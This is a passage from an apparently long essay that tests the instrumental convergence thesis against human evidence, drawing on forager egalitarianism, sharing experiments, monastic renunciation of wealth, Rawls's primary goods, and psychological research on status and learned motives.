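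These practical reasons don't explain everything. The Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi know how to dry meat into light strips that keep, but a good hunter can't use this to build up a private store. A lack of wealth doesn't explain the lack of bosses either. Hawkes, in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, notes that males in all the great apes form dominance hierarchies, though apes have almost no property. Something other than a lack of property must therefore prevent a Hadza man from dominating others.

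Nomadic herders are a useful comparison because they move often but can take their wealth with them. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* describes livestock as durable, easy to hand on and able to multiply, so people with large herds can get richer faster than people with small ones. Moving often therefore doesn't prevent accumulation by itself, and it matters less than whether people have anything worth keeping that will last.

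Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues tested this idea in 2009 with data on 21 small-scale societies. According to *The economics of early inequality*, they distinguished three kinds of wealth: embodied wealth, such as body weight and strength; material wealth, such as land and cattle; and relational wealth, such as exchange partners. Ethnographers judged how much each kind mattered to foragers, herders, and two types of farmers: horticulturalists, who don't use ploughs or buy and sell land, and agriculturalists, who do.

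The researchers used a number called *β* to measure how closely children's wealth followed their parents'. If *β* is 0.2, a family that is 10% richer than its neighbours will tend to have children who are about 2% richer and grandchildren who are hardly richer. If *β* is 0.8, the grandchildren will still tend to be more than 6% richer. Herders and agriculturalists passed on much more of their advantages than foragers and horticulturalists did, and their societies were more unequal.

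The result supports the view that people accumulate when they have something lasting to accumulate. But it can't distinguish this from the effect of restraint by others, since land and herds also come with rules that let owners refuse to share with their neighbours. Horticulturalists grow crops yet resemble foragers, so growing food is evidently not enough to produce lasting inequality.

The Ju/'hoansi do not have a fixed aversion to property. When Lee returned to them in 1999, he learned that they had built up small herds of cattle during the 1970s and 1980s, and that many had come to see paid work as an attractive alternative to subsistence farming. In 1995 the government destroyed every herd in the district because of a cattle disease. The Ju/'hoansi received cash in compensation but were slow to buy more cattle, perhaps because they doubted that cattle were safe or preferred to use the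 money in other ways. Among the Hadza, Stibbard-Hawkes finds that people who expect everyone to share meat have very different ideas about sharing cash or grain.

### What people do when nobody can see

If neighbours' demands discourage people from accumulating, people should try to hide what they have. Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, tested this in rural Kenyan villages, where farming is the main livelihood and relatives and neighbours often expect help. They gave each participant either a smaller or a larger sum to invest in a laboratory game, and randomly varied whether others could see the returns. A woman who received the larger sum could keep this secret by investing no more than the smaller sum, but she then earned less on average.

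Women did invest in this way, giving up expected income to hide how much they had received. The effect was largest among women whose relatives were also taking part. Jakiela and Ozier estimated that women behaved as if relatives and neighbours would take more than 4% of any income they could see. That rate is low compared with what a Hadza hunter might lose, but it comes from a small windfall in an experiment. The participants weren't an unusual group of volunteers, since Jakiela and Ozier invited every household in each village to send someone, and about 80% of the people their team surveyed beforehand came.

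Women who hide money from their relatives want to keep more of it than the customs of sharing would leave them. They may want it for their children's school fees or for a business, so hiding it suggests that money is useful, not that they are greedy. A person can also accept a duty to share and still try to limit how much they give.

People sometimes give without being pressured. In *Altruism, Insurance, and Costly Solidarity Commitments*, Barrett, Nourani and colleagues randomly gave households in rural Ghana either private or public cash payments every other month for a year. The results didn't fit the usual models, in which people help each other only because they expect something in return, so they explain them with a mixture of altruism and social pressure. They suggest that people who receive money in private may be freer to give it to those who need it most, because fewer people ask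 them for it.

Both experiments involve farmers, so they are indirect evidence about foragers. The best test among foragers comes from *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (2025), by Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues. They asked 117 Hadza, in private, to redistribute food between themselves and another member of their camp. Participants sometimes started with more than the other person and sometimes with less, and they could give or take food, so they could make the shares equal in both cases.

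Most people didn't divide the food equally. Among those who started with more, 40.9% gave some away, but 30% took even more. Among those who started with less, 58.8% took food, often more than they needed for an equal split. The most common decision overall was to take everything. When people started with less, the shares were roughly equal on average, but only because some took nothing and others took more than half.

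Dolan (2026) explains in *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers* that both versions were the same 12-token game and differed only in the starting position. This makes it harder to argue that the Hadza have a fixed ideal of fair shares, which should have led to the same division each time. It also suggests that people's choices depended partly on how the game presented the tokens. A participant who took everything could have expected to share it later, when others in camp asked, so private greed in the game is compatible with a good deal of generosity afterwards.

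The experiment is still strong evidence against the idea that the Hadza share because each of them wants everyone to have the same. Smith and colleagues think self-interest could maintain widespread sharing if others enforce it, or that people might follow norms of fairness only because of outside pressure. Hadza with more experience of other cultures were also more willing to accept having less than someone else. So people who enter a market economy may become less inclined to demand a share, which would make it easier for their neighbours to get rich.

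### How typical were these societies?

Many writers have treated small, mobile, egalitarian bands as the original human way of life. If they were right, people pursued little wealth or power for most of their history, and the modern appetite for both might be a recent product of farming and states. According to The Conversation's *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought*, anthropologists developed this view of early humans at a 1966 conference called Man the Hunter. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticises a common argument for it, that strong equality must have been innate in our early ancestors because it is common among modern hunter-gatherers.

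Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reviewed evidence from 34 regions of the world and found that people who don't farm often live in larger, more settled, more unequal and more politically stratified groups than is usually assumed. The best-known case is the peoples of the Pacific coast of North America, who lived largely on fish, stored it for the winter, and had hereditary nobles and slaves. Using finds from 27 archaeological sites of the African Middle Stone Age, Singh and Glowacki argue that such societies probably existed by about 130,000 years ago, if not earlier.

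The evidence from living and recent peoples is much stronger than the evidence from the distant past. An archaeological site can show that people stayed in one place or caught a lot of fish, but it seldom shows who gave orders. Modern egalitarian foragers are also a poor guide to the past. The Ju/'hoansi whom Lee studied traded with neighbours who owned cattle, and ancient foragers may have been better off on a rich stretch of coast than in the Kalahari.

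The same people may also have been equal at some times and unequal at others. Archaeologists have found grand burials and monuments made by foragers between 40,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Farewell to the childhood of man*, Wengrow and Graeber propose that Ice Age groups deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality because their lives changed so much with the seasons. If they did, their equality can't have come from a permanent dislike of rank.

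*Egalitarianism is not Equality* (Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, 2025) found that societies anthropologists call egalitarian are often unequal in seven areas, including leadership, reproduction, land and the standing of men and women. It proposes defining an egalitarian society as one where circumstances let most people secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. On this definition, equality is mostly a by-product of many people looking after their own interests.

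*Egalitarianism is not uniform*, a published reply by Meliou and Ramoglou, calls for including intersectionality, the idea that characteristics such as gender and age combine to shape a person's position. This is reasonable, since Woodburn's claim covered only adult men, and a society where any man can refuse an order may still give a young woman little say over whom she marries.

None of these critics denies that some societies restrain accumulation. Stibbard-Hawkes says that egalitarian societies are "not mythical", but that they depend on people arguing, demanding shares and insulting those who have too much. But if unequal foragers were common, equality is something that particular groups achieve under particular conditions, not a natural state that everyone else lost through farming.

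### Ambition and restraint

People would probably not insult good hunters or kill domineering men if nobody tried to rise above the others. Boehm concluded that humans are as inclined to compete for rank as the other great apes. His proposal that followers were dominating their leaders met resistance at first, but he later wrote that it had become widely accepted.

The amount of levelling is only a rough guide to the amount of ambition, though. A few dangerous men are enough to make everybody watchful, just as Hobbes thought that a minority who love conquest would force modest people to seek power. The Ju/'hoansi insult every successful hunter, whether or not he is proud, so the custom shows that they fear arrogance but not how many of them are arrogant. It also doesn't show why ambitious men want power. Some may want it to get meat or wives, and others may just enjoy being in charge.

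The people who do the levelling are also pursuing generic means. A camp that unites against a bully is using allies to gain power over him, and a neighbour who demands meat is acquiring a resource. Most of them seem to want control over their own lives. Course notes from SIUE, an American university, give Boehm's maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Participants in the laboratory experiments on power also cared more about making their own decisions than about ruling others, although some paid for power over strangers.

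Levelling is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that wealth and power are useful. A Hadza man who controlled the camp's meat could do a great deal with it, which is why the others won't let him control it. Levelling is a more serious problem for the claim that people will pursue wealth and power, because whether an attempt is worth making depends on its chance of success and the consequences of failure. Where every neighbour can leave, refuse or shoot him with a poisoned arrow, a man who tries to take control is unlikely to succeed and may be killed. If he has any aim that requires staying alive and on good terms with the camp, he does better to play down the size of his kill.

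Preventing accumulation has drawbacks. Buitron, Mühlfried and Steinmüller (2026), in *Nightmare egalitarianism*, point to the envy, mistrust and violence that can come with making people equal. Equality also reduces the reward for extra work, and Woodburn thought that only simple hunting and gathering economies could keep people so detached from property without making them poorer. A farmer who had to give away seed corn, for example, would have nothing to plant.

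Levelling works best where no one is much stronger than anyone else. Boehm observed that a whole community can easily kill a man who has no bodyguards or loyal police. Someone who has stored enough food to feed guards is harder to kill, because other people depend on that store and have a reason to defend it. Among four African hunter-gatherer groups, the three closest to Woodburn's immediate-return type use more methods of levelling than the fourth, where people wait longer for the return on their work. Immediate-return groups seem to succeed by acting early, when a hunter can boast only of a large animal that everyone will share.

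## What about people whose goals forbid wealth?

A Hadza hunter owns little partly because his neighbours won't let him keep more. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty may own even less, although nobody takes anything from him. He is a harder case for the instrumental convergence thesis because one of his own goals forbids wealth.

For any generally useful means, some possible final goal rules it out. Someone whose final goal is to own nothing can't reach it by getting rich, and someone who wants above all to be surprised by life has no use for a perfect forecast. So no means can help with all goals. Bostrom's wording allows for this, since he wrote only of "a wide range" of goals.

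Gallow wouldn't try to become a billionaire because pursuing a billion would demand too much of him, but he thinks having it would be useful. In the formula for when an attempt is rational, *V* is the value of having the thing, and for him it is positive. For someone whose goal is to own nothing, *V* is negative, so he should refuse the money even if someone offered it to him for free.

### Three rules against owning

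Monks in Theravada Buddhism, the main religion of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, may not accept gold, silver or money, have someone else accept it, or let someone deposit it for them. A monk who breaks this rule must give up what was received and confess. This is a lesser offence than sex or theft, for which monks are expelled, according to Thanissaro's translation of the monks' code, *Bhikkhu Pāṭimokkha*.

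The *Theravāda Vinayapiṭaka*, a collection of monastic rules and the stories behind them, describes how the rule against monks accepting gold and silver began. A monk called Upananda asked a layman for a coin. The man paid, then complained to others that monks accepted gold and silver just as householders did. The Buddha heard about it, rebuked Upananda and made the rule.

Monks can't accept jewels, land or livestock either, but a monk may name a lay steward to manage money that people give for his support. Vinaya Class' *Money*, a set of notes on the monastic rules, explains that the rules free monks from buying and selling while letting others support them with money. A monk's medicine still costs money, so someone else has to hold the funds for him.

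Jainism, another Indian religion, has a stricter rule. Its monks and nuns take a vow of non-possession. Monks of the Digambara sect give up even their clothes and keep little more than a water gourd and a broom of peacock feathers for brushing insects out of the way. Monks of the Śvetāmbara sect wear white robes and don't think this breaks the vow. Lay Jains can take a milder vow to limit what they own, and many have been successful merchants.

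The Franciscans, the Catholic order that Francis of Assisi founded in the early thirteenth century, tried to own nothing, even as a group. They still needed food, robes and houses, so popes took ownership of these things and let the friars use them. The friars saw themselves as something like dinner guests, who may eat the food without owning it and can't sue if the host takes the plate away.

Pope John XXII ended this arrangement in 1322. According to Santo Sepulcro's *John XXII*, he called it ridiculous to pretend that every scrap of food the friars ate belonged to the pope. He refused to own their goods in future, which forced them to accept ownership. His legal argument was about things that people use up. A friar can live in a house that someone else owns, but once he has eaten a piece of cheese, the pope has nothing left to own. The British Academy's *Papal documents relating to Franciscan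 poverty* includes his later defense of this argument against a critic. He also argued that giving up property helps a religious life only by freeing people from worry, and that the friars worried about their goods as much as ever. In 1323, in *Quum inter nonnullos*, he declared it heretical to insist that Christ and his disciples had owned nothing.

The friars did give up some power, since a person who can't sell a house or defend it in court has less control over it than an owner does. But they kept most of what makes food and houses useful. They are an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis only if the thesis is about owning resources rather than being able to use them.

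Poverty can also be a means. If monks avoid money because trade would distract them from meditation, they have concluded that money would hinder their goal more than help it. Many Franciscans saw poverty as a way to imitate Christ, which is closer to a final goal, because a rich person can't imitate a poor one, however well they use their money.

### Poor monks in rich monasteries

The sociologist Max Weber noted that monks rejected wealth, but their disciplined way of life kept producing it, so reformers repeatedly had to found stricter orders.

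Suppose a farming family produces 100 a year and lives on 95, while the same number of monks produce 100 and live on 75. After 30 years the family has saved 150 and the monks 750. If two sons divide the family's savings, each starts with 75, a tenth of what the monastery has. Monks have no heirs, so nobody divides the monastery's savings.

The Cistercians broke away from richer monasteries in 1098 to live more simply. They settled in remote places, refused many of the usual sources of monastic income and farmed with the help of lay brothers. By the thirteenth century, English Cistercian abbeys were selling large amounts of wool to Italian merchants, sometimes years in advance.

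Buddhist monasteries also managed money. In *Doing Business for the Lord*, Schopen (1994) studied a monastic code from northern India with rules for lending money at interest and for written loan contracts. In the code's account of how lending began, donors gave money for building upkeep, but the monks put it in a storeroom while the buildings decayed. The Buddha then told them to lend it out and pay for repairs with the interest.

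A research summary from the Glorisun Global Network describes similar rules on permanent endowments, written wills and advertised fund drives. Monks could sell rice below the market price, deal in expensive cloth and provide hospice care. Some monasteries also owned people, the subject of Schopen's *The Monastic Ownership of Servants or Slaves*. Monastic codes record what was allowed, so they are weak evidence of how many monasteries lent money or how much they made.

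Monasteries grew partly because people thought well of monks. According to Education About Asia, a teaching journal, lay Buddhists saw the monastic community as a "field of merit", meaning that a gift to it earned the giver more religious merit than any other good deed. A reputation for living simply could therefore attract wealth.

Monasteries existed for prayer, study and meditation, and their members had promised to own nothing, yet many acquired land and money because they needed to repair buildings and survive failed harvests. This is good evidence that wealth is useful even for aims that seem opposed to it, but weaker evidence that monks planned to get rich. Some abbots probably just liked wealth. Monasteries that refused endowments may also have closed after a few bad years, leaving mostly the richer ones for historians to study.

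### What renouncers still seek

People who give up money usually still need patrons. In the Upananda story, the layman's complaint was dangerous to the monks because they lived on gifts and depended on the respect of the people who fed them. The rule against money therefore helped them keep laypeople's support, as well as protecting their virtue.

Many renouncers also want knowledge. Tibetan monks in western China study Buddhist texts and perform paid rituals for households (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues 2022, *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*). They also receive part of the donations to their monastery and may accept gifts of food and money. The Franciscans became prominent teachers at medieval universities, although Francis had been wary of book learning. Anyone who wants to spread a teaching also needs followers, and Francis attracted thousands in his lifetime.

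Self-control may be the most useful means that people who renounce wealth seek. Someone who can go without comfort, sleep or regular meals needs less money for almost any project, so training in self-control partly replaces wealth.

Many Christian monks and friars, however, promise to obey a superior, giving up the kind of control over their own lives that participants in the laboratory experiments on power paid to keep. Obedience may still benefit a monk by sparing him many decisions and stopping him from leaving his prayers whenever he is bored, but it is a large sacrifice of something most people value.

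### Does everyone have a reason to want more?

Political philosophers had a similar argument in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, talents, religion or aims in life. To give them a basis for choosing, he supposed they would want "primary goods", which are useful whatever a person's aims are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists money as one of these goods, along with basic freedoms, opportunities, positions of power and whatever in a society helps people respect themselves. People behind the veil are in much the same position as the woman who kept cash because she didn't know whether she would want the medicine or the train ticket.

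Rawls also claimed that it is always rational to want more of these goods, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's thesis. The philosopher Adina Schwartz disputed Rawls's claim in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), arguing that some people's plans of life would go worse if they had more wealth. One example is a socialist who believes that a good life consists of fulfilling work and that more than modest wealth would get in the way.

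Rawls had partly anticipated this objection. The revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999) keeps his remark that some people may turn out not to want more, for religious or other reasons, but that nobody would force them to accept it. A monk, for example, is no worse off for having a right to money, because he can refuse it.

This is a good answer if all that matters is what the monk himself receives, but it is less good if his aim depends on how other people live. In *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Kis (2002) compares a society based on private property and markets with one based on shared ownership and lasting obligations to relatives and neighbours. Someone who wants to live in the second kind of society can turn down their own share of a market economy's wealth, but they can't stop their neighbours from getting rich and no longer needing them. Kis concludes that primary goods can't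 be neutral between people's aims.

Another part of Rawls's argument is in tension with the claim that everyone wants more. He recommended comparing societies by how well off their worst-off members would be, partly because he thought people behind the veil of ignorance care "very little, if anything" about gains above a guaranteed minimum. People can want more without wanting it much, so the two claims are consistent, but the wish for more then looks rather weak.

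In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), Rawls replied to Schwartz and other critics that wealth includes both what people own privately and the resources they can use as members of a body such as a university or a church. In this sense a monk in a well-endowed monastery has wealth. Rawls later based primary goods on what free and equal citizens need, instead of on what people happen to want. This protects his theory of justice from the example of the monk, but the same change can't protect the instrumental convergence thesis, which is a prediction about what agents will pursue.

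### How common is renunciation, and who pays for it?

Nobody has counted the people who have given up wealth, but anthropologists have studied lifelong religious celibacy, which often goes with renouncing wealth. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices across different world religions* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) found records of such celibacy in 51 of 352 societies, though ethnographers may have missed it in others. Up to 40% of men in early twentieth-century Mongolia were Buddhist monks. Thailand had 213,175 monks in 1976, roughly 1% of its men, and many Thai men are monks only for a time.

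Celibacy was most common in monogamous societies, and probably more common where people could inherit land. Šaffa and colleagues think that parents use it to reduce competition between their children. A family with one farm and three sons can keep the farm whole if two of them enter a monastery. If so, one person's renunciation helps his relatives keep their wealth.

Micheletti and colleagues tested this idea in 21 Tibetan villages in Gansu province, where monks inherit nothing and later-born sons are the most likely to become monks. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers weren't monks, and about as many as only sons. Fathers with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers.

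Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that the second comparison included men with only one son, who hardly ever send him to a monastery. They also pointed out that 1.75 may not be enough, because two ordinary brothers who each have the average number of children together have 2 times the average, more than a monk and his brother.

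In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (2023), Micheletti and colleagues compared 134 first-born men who each had one younger brother. Those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others. They argued that the family could benefit without a doubling, because younger brothers had only 0.45 children on average, compared with 1.08 for first-borns. Two ordinary brothers would therefore have 1.53 children in total, so a monk's brother would need about 1.42 times as many children as other first-borns to match them. But some men in the study were still in their teens, and younger brothers had had less time to start families, so the true threshold is probably higher.

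When Micheletti and colleagues included only fathers with at least two sons, those with a monk son had about 1.14 times as many grandchildren as those without one. With just 236 men, the result was compatible with anything from 14% fewer grandchildren to about 50% more. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that sending a son to the monastery benefits a family, but there is no clear sign of a large harm either.

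Older relatives may benefit too. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, followed 713 Tibetans aged 50 or over for about seven years. In households with a monk, 4.2% died, compared with 9.5% in other households. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, wealth and several other factors. However, only 54 people died, and healthier families may have been more willing to send a son to a monastery.

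Tibetan parents usually sent these boys to the monastery when they were between 7 and 10 years old. Some wanted religious merit or had a son who was interested in monks. Others were too poor to support another child or wanted to keep their land or herd undivided. A boy of eight is unlikely to have chosen poverty as his final goal, so the number of monks overstates how many people have goals that forbid wealth. Some monks may come to share the monastery's aims as they grow up, and others may stay because people who leave face strong public disapproval.

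## Is the pursuit planned, or driven by evolved motives?

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives grow out of earlier motives and then continue without them. A Tibetan boy whose parents send him to a monastery at eight did not plan to become a monk. If he refuses to leave at forty, he may have come to want the life for its own sake.

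People could become attached to money, power, knowledge or status in the same way. Such learned attachment is another possible explanation of why people pursue these things, besides means-end planning and evolved drives.

### How people become attached to a means

Allport gave the example of a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs the wages, but his longing for the sea may even have grown. Allport also described a good craftsman who can't bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work costs him money, and a student who picks a subject because the class meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in it for life.

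These are observations from everyday life, and the sailor may have enjoyed the sea from the start. Allport also cited experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often kept doing it when full, and rats trained on a long, difficult path used it for a time even after they had learned an easy one. But the rats may only have been following a habit, while the sailor misses the sea and might give something up to go back.

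The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practice turns a means into an end, he argued, people should crave the things they have practised most, but nobody craves getting dressed. Allport replied that this happens only with unfinished skills and goals. A learner driver is eager to master driving, but the eagerness fades once driving becomes automatic. Art and science can keep people's interest for life because nobody ever completes them. Wealth and status would fit this account too, since a person can always have more of them.

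The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained the desire for money differently. Lea and Webley describe his view that something repeatedly paired only with food becomes rewarding itself, but mainly to hungry people. Money is paired with so many rewards that people want it whether or not they are hungry, cold or bored. Like Mill's account, this one explains people's attachment to money by its many uses.

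### Telling the explanations apart

Planning, evolved drives and learned attachments predict different behaviour in four situations.

| Situation | Planning | Evolved drive | Learned attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing stops being useful | People stop seeking it once they notice | They go on seeking it | They go on, at least for a while |
| Strangers play a single game, with nothing to gain later | They give up nothing for it | They give something up | They give something up if the game resembles past experience |
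| Children are too young to reason about its uses | They don't seek it | They may already seek it | They seek it only after enough experience |
| The thing is new, and no ancestor knew it | People seek it once they understand it | They ignore it unless it resembles something older | They come to want it gradually |

None of these tests is perfect. Planners can be careless, like the people who earned more chocolates than they could eat. A drive can also appear late, as sexual desire does, so its absence in a small child proves little. Animals can respond to new things that resemble old ones. Lea and Webley mention a greylag goose that tried to hatch an Easter egg.

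### Applause from strangers

*The Fight for the Alpha Position* (Loch, Yaziji and Langen, 2000) applied the first test to status. If people want status only for the resources it brings, they should stop competing for it when no resources are at stake.

In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler tried this with 80 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who played in groups of four. Each player started with 30 cards and, in the first stage, chose how many to send to the experimenter. The experimenter mixed the group's cards together and drew one, and its owner won the stage. The experimenter then added blank cards to the winner's remaining cards to make 30 again, and drew one from these 30. If it wasn't blank, the winner got $20.

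A player who sends *x* cards, while the other three send *Y* between them, can expect to win

20 × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) × (30 − *x*)/30 dollars.

The first fraction is the chance of winning the first stage, and the second is the chance of then winning the money. Sending more cards raises the first and lowers the second. If all four players care only about money, and each makes the best choice given what the others do, they will each send about 13 cards.

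The experimenter announced the first-stage winner in groups totaling 36 students and encouraged the others in each group to congratulate the winner. These students sent 17.7 cards on average, compared with 16.1 among the other 44. If only one player sends the extra 1.6 cards, that player gives up about 12 cents in expected winnings. If all four do, each gives up about 27 cents and nobody becomes more likely to be congratulated.

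The players parted afterwards, so a planner had little reason to pay for applause, although students at the same university might expect to meet again. Only the men sent more cards with applause (19.7) than without it (16.7). Women sent about 15.3 either way, and one who won the first stage said she was a bit embarrassed. Huberman and colleagues couldn't tell whether women cared less about status or just responded differently to this sign of it. Later, in 2004, they reported that people in five countries would give up money for applause, though to different degrees.

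These results, like the experiments in which people paid for power over strangers, are evidence against planning. They don't help distinguish an evolved drive from a learned attachment, because by the age of 20 a student has spent years in classrooms where applause came with good marks, friends and proud parents, and could have learned to value it.

### Is status a basic motive?

The best case for an evolved drive comes from a much larger body of research. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. People defer to the powerful, by contrast, because they have to.

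Anderson and colleagues set four criteria for a fundamental motive. Success or failure in satisfying it must affect people's long-term well-being and health. It must lead to many kinds of behaviour aimed at its goal. It must not derive from another motive, and it must operate across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

They found support for all four. In a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected were happier, even after the researchers accounted for how well their other social needs were met. Business students who gained status when they moved from university to work became happier, and those who lost status became less happy. A review of 208 stress experiments found that tasks in which others might judge a person badly raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as other unpleasant tasks. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven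 in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a better job title.

The third criterion matters most for instrumental convergence. Piped clean water improves health everywhere, and people will go to great lengths to get it, but nobody wants the pipes for their own sake. Anderson and colleagues tested whether people want status only because they want others to like and accept them. They found that status predicted well-being in every study that controlled for acceptance. People also pursue status in ways that don't make them better liked, such as boasting about their abilities or refusing to ask for help.

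This is good evidence that the wish for status differs from the wish to belong. But status brings influence and better access to scarce resources, and a planner who wanted those would also boast and refuse help. The survey of job titles doesn't rule out planning either, because a better title can lead to a better-paid job. Anderson and colleagues themselves say that the rewards of status in present-day societies would probably be enough to make people pursue it, even without an evolutionary explanation.

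The evidence on power makes planning a less satisfactory explanation. Power brings many of the same benefits as status, so planners should want both about equally. Yet Anderson and colleagues report that nearly everyone seems to care about status, while some people avoid power. They suggest that society approves more of seeking respect than of seeking power, or that status is safer because people band together to remove the powerful. If status is safer, even a planner would have a reason to prefer it.

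People also restrain their pursuit of status when it might cause trouble. In one study, 55% of people wanted to be at or near the top of groups they belonged to, such as a workplace or sports team. Later experiments suggested that those who chose a lower rank did so because they thought the group expected it. An evolved drive may therefore make people want respect, while they use planning to decide when to pursue it.

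### What children want before they can plan

Children don't start out wanting money the way adults do. Lea and Webley describe research in which children came to understand money in stages as they learned how to operate in the adult economy. This fits planning or learning better than an evolved drive.

Curiosity appears in babies long before they could work out that knowledge will be useful, and many other animals seek information too. Lea and Webley note that dogs put time and effort into sniffing lampposts, and chaffinches into listening to each other's songs. They regard continuity with other species and an obvious benefit for survival or reproduction as marks of evolved motives, and curiosity has both, while the desire for money has neither.

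The evidence from children is less useful for status. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which schoolchildren who cared about belonging to the popular group avoided asking questions in class even when they didn't understand the lesson. But children old enough to answer such a survey have already had years to learn what popularity brings. Many studies of younger children use "status" to mean being liked, so Anderson and colleagues left those studies out.

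### Money, degrees and patents

Degrees and patents, like money, are too recent for natural selection to have produced a drive for them. People who grow up without money quickly start using it when they move to a society that has it. An inventor can want a patent just from understanding that it stops others from copying the invention.

People also change what they use as money when its usefulness changes, as a planner would. Prisoners of war have used cigarettes as money, valuing them at more than they were worth for smoking. When the rouble collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, many Russian businesses went back to barter. In Central Europe, where dollars and Deutschmarks were easier to get, people used those instead, according to Lea and Webley.

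Lea and Webley think people also become attached to particular forms of money. Americans largely rejected a new dollar coin in 1979, and the British press was furious when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983. But a new coin is of little use until other people accept it, and Lea and Webley cite a study that explained the American case entirely in practical terms. They also point out that the public rejected electronic cash cards despite the cards' technical advantages. Since then, paying by phone has become routine in countries such as China and Kenya, which suggests that the cards weren't useful enough.

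An evolved motive can drive the pursuit of something recent. A degree can lead to a better salary, and it also earns respect. Loch and colleagues describe a German firm that set managers' car budgets by rank, with enough for a small, medium or large BMW. When a junior manager negotiated a medium BMW within the smaller budget, the outcry led the firm to specify which models each rank could buy. The managers' anger makes sense if the cars showed who ranked above whom, and a concern for rank could have evolved long before cars existed.

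Lea and Webley also cite a brain-imaging experiment that offered people money in the form of vouchers for an online bookshop. Vouchers available at once activated parts of the brain associated with immediate reward, even though any books would take days to arrive. Lea and Webley take this as evidence that people want money for more than what it buys. But planners may also enjoy making progress towards a goal, so the result is at most weak evidence against planning.

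### The reasons people give

When people explain why they save or study, they mostly describe plans. American families could tell interviewers how much they wanted to set aside for emergencies. Students commonly say they go to university to get a better job, and many also say they want to learn about things that interest them.

These answers are weak evidence on their own, because people can find sensible reasons for things they would do anyway. A reason may also be out of date. The student in Allport's example could truthfully say that he chose his subject for its convenient hours, but that would not explain why he was still studying it twenty years later.

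Behaviour that changes when the reason for it changes is better evidence of planning. After reunification, East Germans started saving more, except for civil servants, whose jobs stayed secure. A general drive to hoard would not explain this difference, so at least this saving looks planned. Even so, people can plan how much to save because of a fear of poverty that they never chose.

### How selection can turn a means into an end

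An animal that wants food, rank, information or companions can benefit from them without knowing that they help it reproduce. Sex is a clear human example, since people who use contraception want sex while preventing reproduction, which is what made the desire spread. Natural selection has made people want sex for its own sake.

A direct desire can work better than calculation when benefits are hard to foresee. Suppose earning a neighbour's respect takes effort worth 1 and brings benefits worth 3 on average, mostly years later. An ancestor who can foresee only a quarter of the benefits expects 0.75 and doesn't bother. An ancestor who simply enjoys respect makes the effort and gains 2 on average, so a heritable taste for respect will tend to spread. If life changes and respect brings only 0.5, people with this taste will lose 0.5 each time, while a planner still won't make the effort.

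Loch and colleagues give an evolutionary explanation of rank. Animals that fight over every meal get hurt, even when they win, so they do better to settle disputes with a show of strength. Strong animals that give way too easily get less food, and weak ones that pick too many fights get injured. Both leave fewer offspring, so evolution favours animals that care about rank and judge their own accurately. Loch and colleagues also cite experiments in which male vervet monkeys had high blood serotonin while dominant and much lower levels after losing their position. This shows that rank affects the monkeys' bodies, but not that the monkeys want rank.

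If this explanation is right, the human pursuit of status, knowledge and allies reflects convergence in what selection favoured, and does not show that individuals worked out that these things were useful. Species that live in very different ways seek information, and nearly all primate groups have some kind of hierarchy, which suggests information and rank are useful in many environments.

This is still weaker evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis than it may appear, because the thesis is about agents with different final goals, whereas selection always favours whatever leaves more descendants. Rank may help almost any primate that needs food and mates but be of little use to someone who only wants to prove theorems. But leaving descendants involves finding food, avoiding disease, settling disputes and raising children, so a means that helps with all of these is useful for a fairly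 wide range of tasks.

### Objections to the evolutionary explanation

If the desire for status evolved, people should pursue status even when it has no use, and should do so in every society. The experiment with applause and the review by Anderson and colleagues broadly support this. But we would expect much the same if people learned to want status, because it brings rewards in every society. A clean test would need people who grew up where respect brought no benefits, and there may be none, since Anderson and colleagues think that status differences arise in all human groups. They also say that evidence from other cultures is scant, and leave open whether genes or early experiences explain why some people want status more than others.

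Sex differences don't settle the question either. The men in the American card game paid for applause and the women did not, which fits the idea that men evolved to compete harder for rank. But across the wider research, Anderson and colleagues found little evidence that the motive works differently in men and women, and one 2013 study suggested that women cared more about status.

A more general objection is that a flexible drive can explain almost anything. Loch and colleagues say that people can gain status from hunting, healing, singing or mathematics, and that a group can agree on any symbol of status. Allport criticized this kind of theory in 1937. McDougall traced both a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac and a mother's care for her children to the parental instinct, and other psychologists had very different lists of basic motives. The idea of a status drive does make some testable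 predictions, such as that people will pay for applause from strangers. But nobody can test it by looking at what people compete over, since any object would fit.

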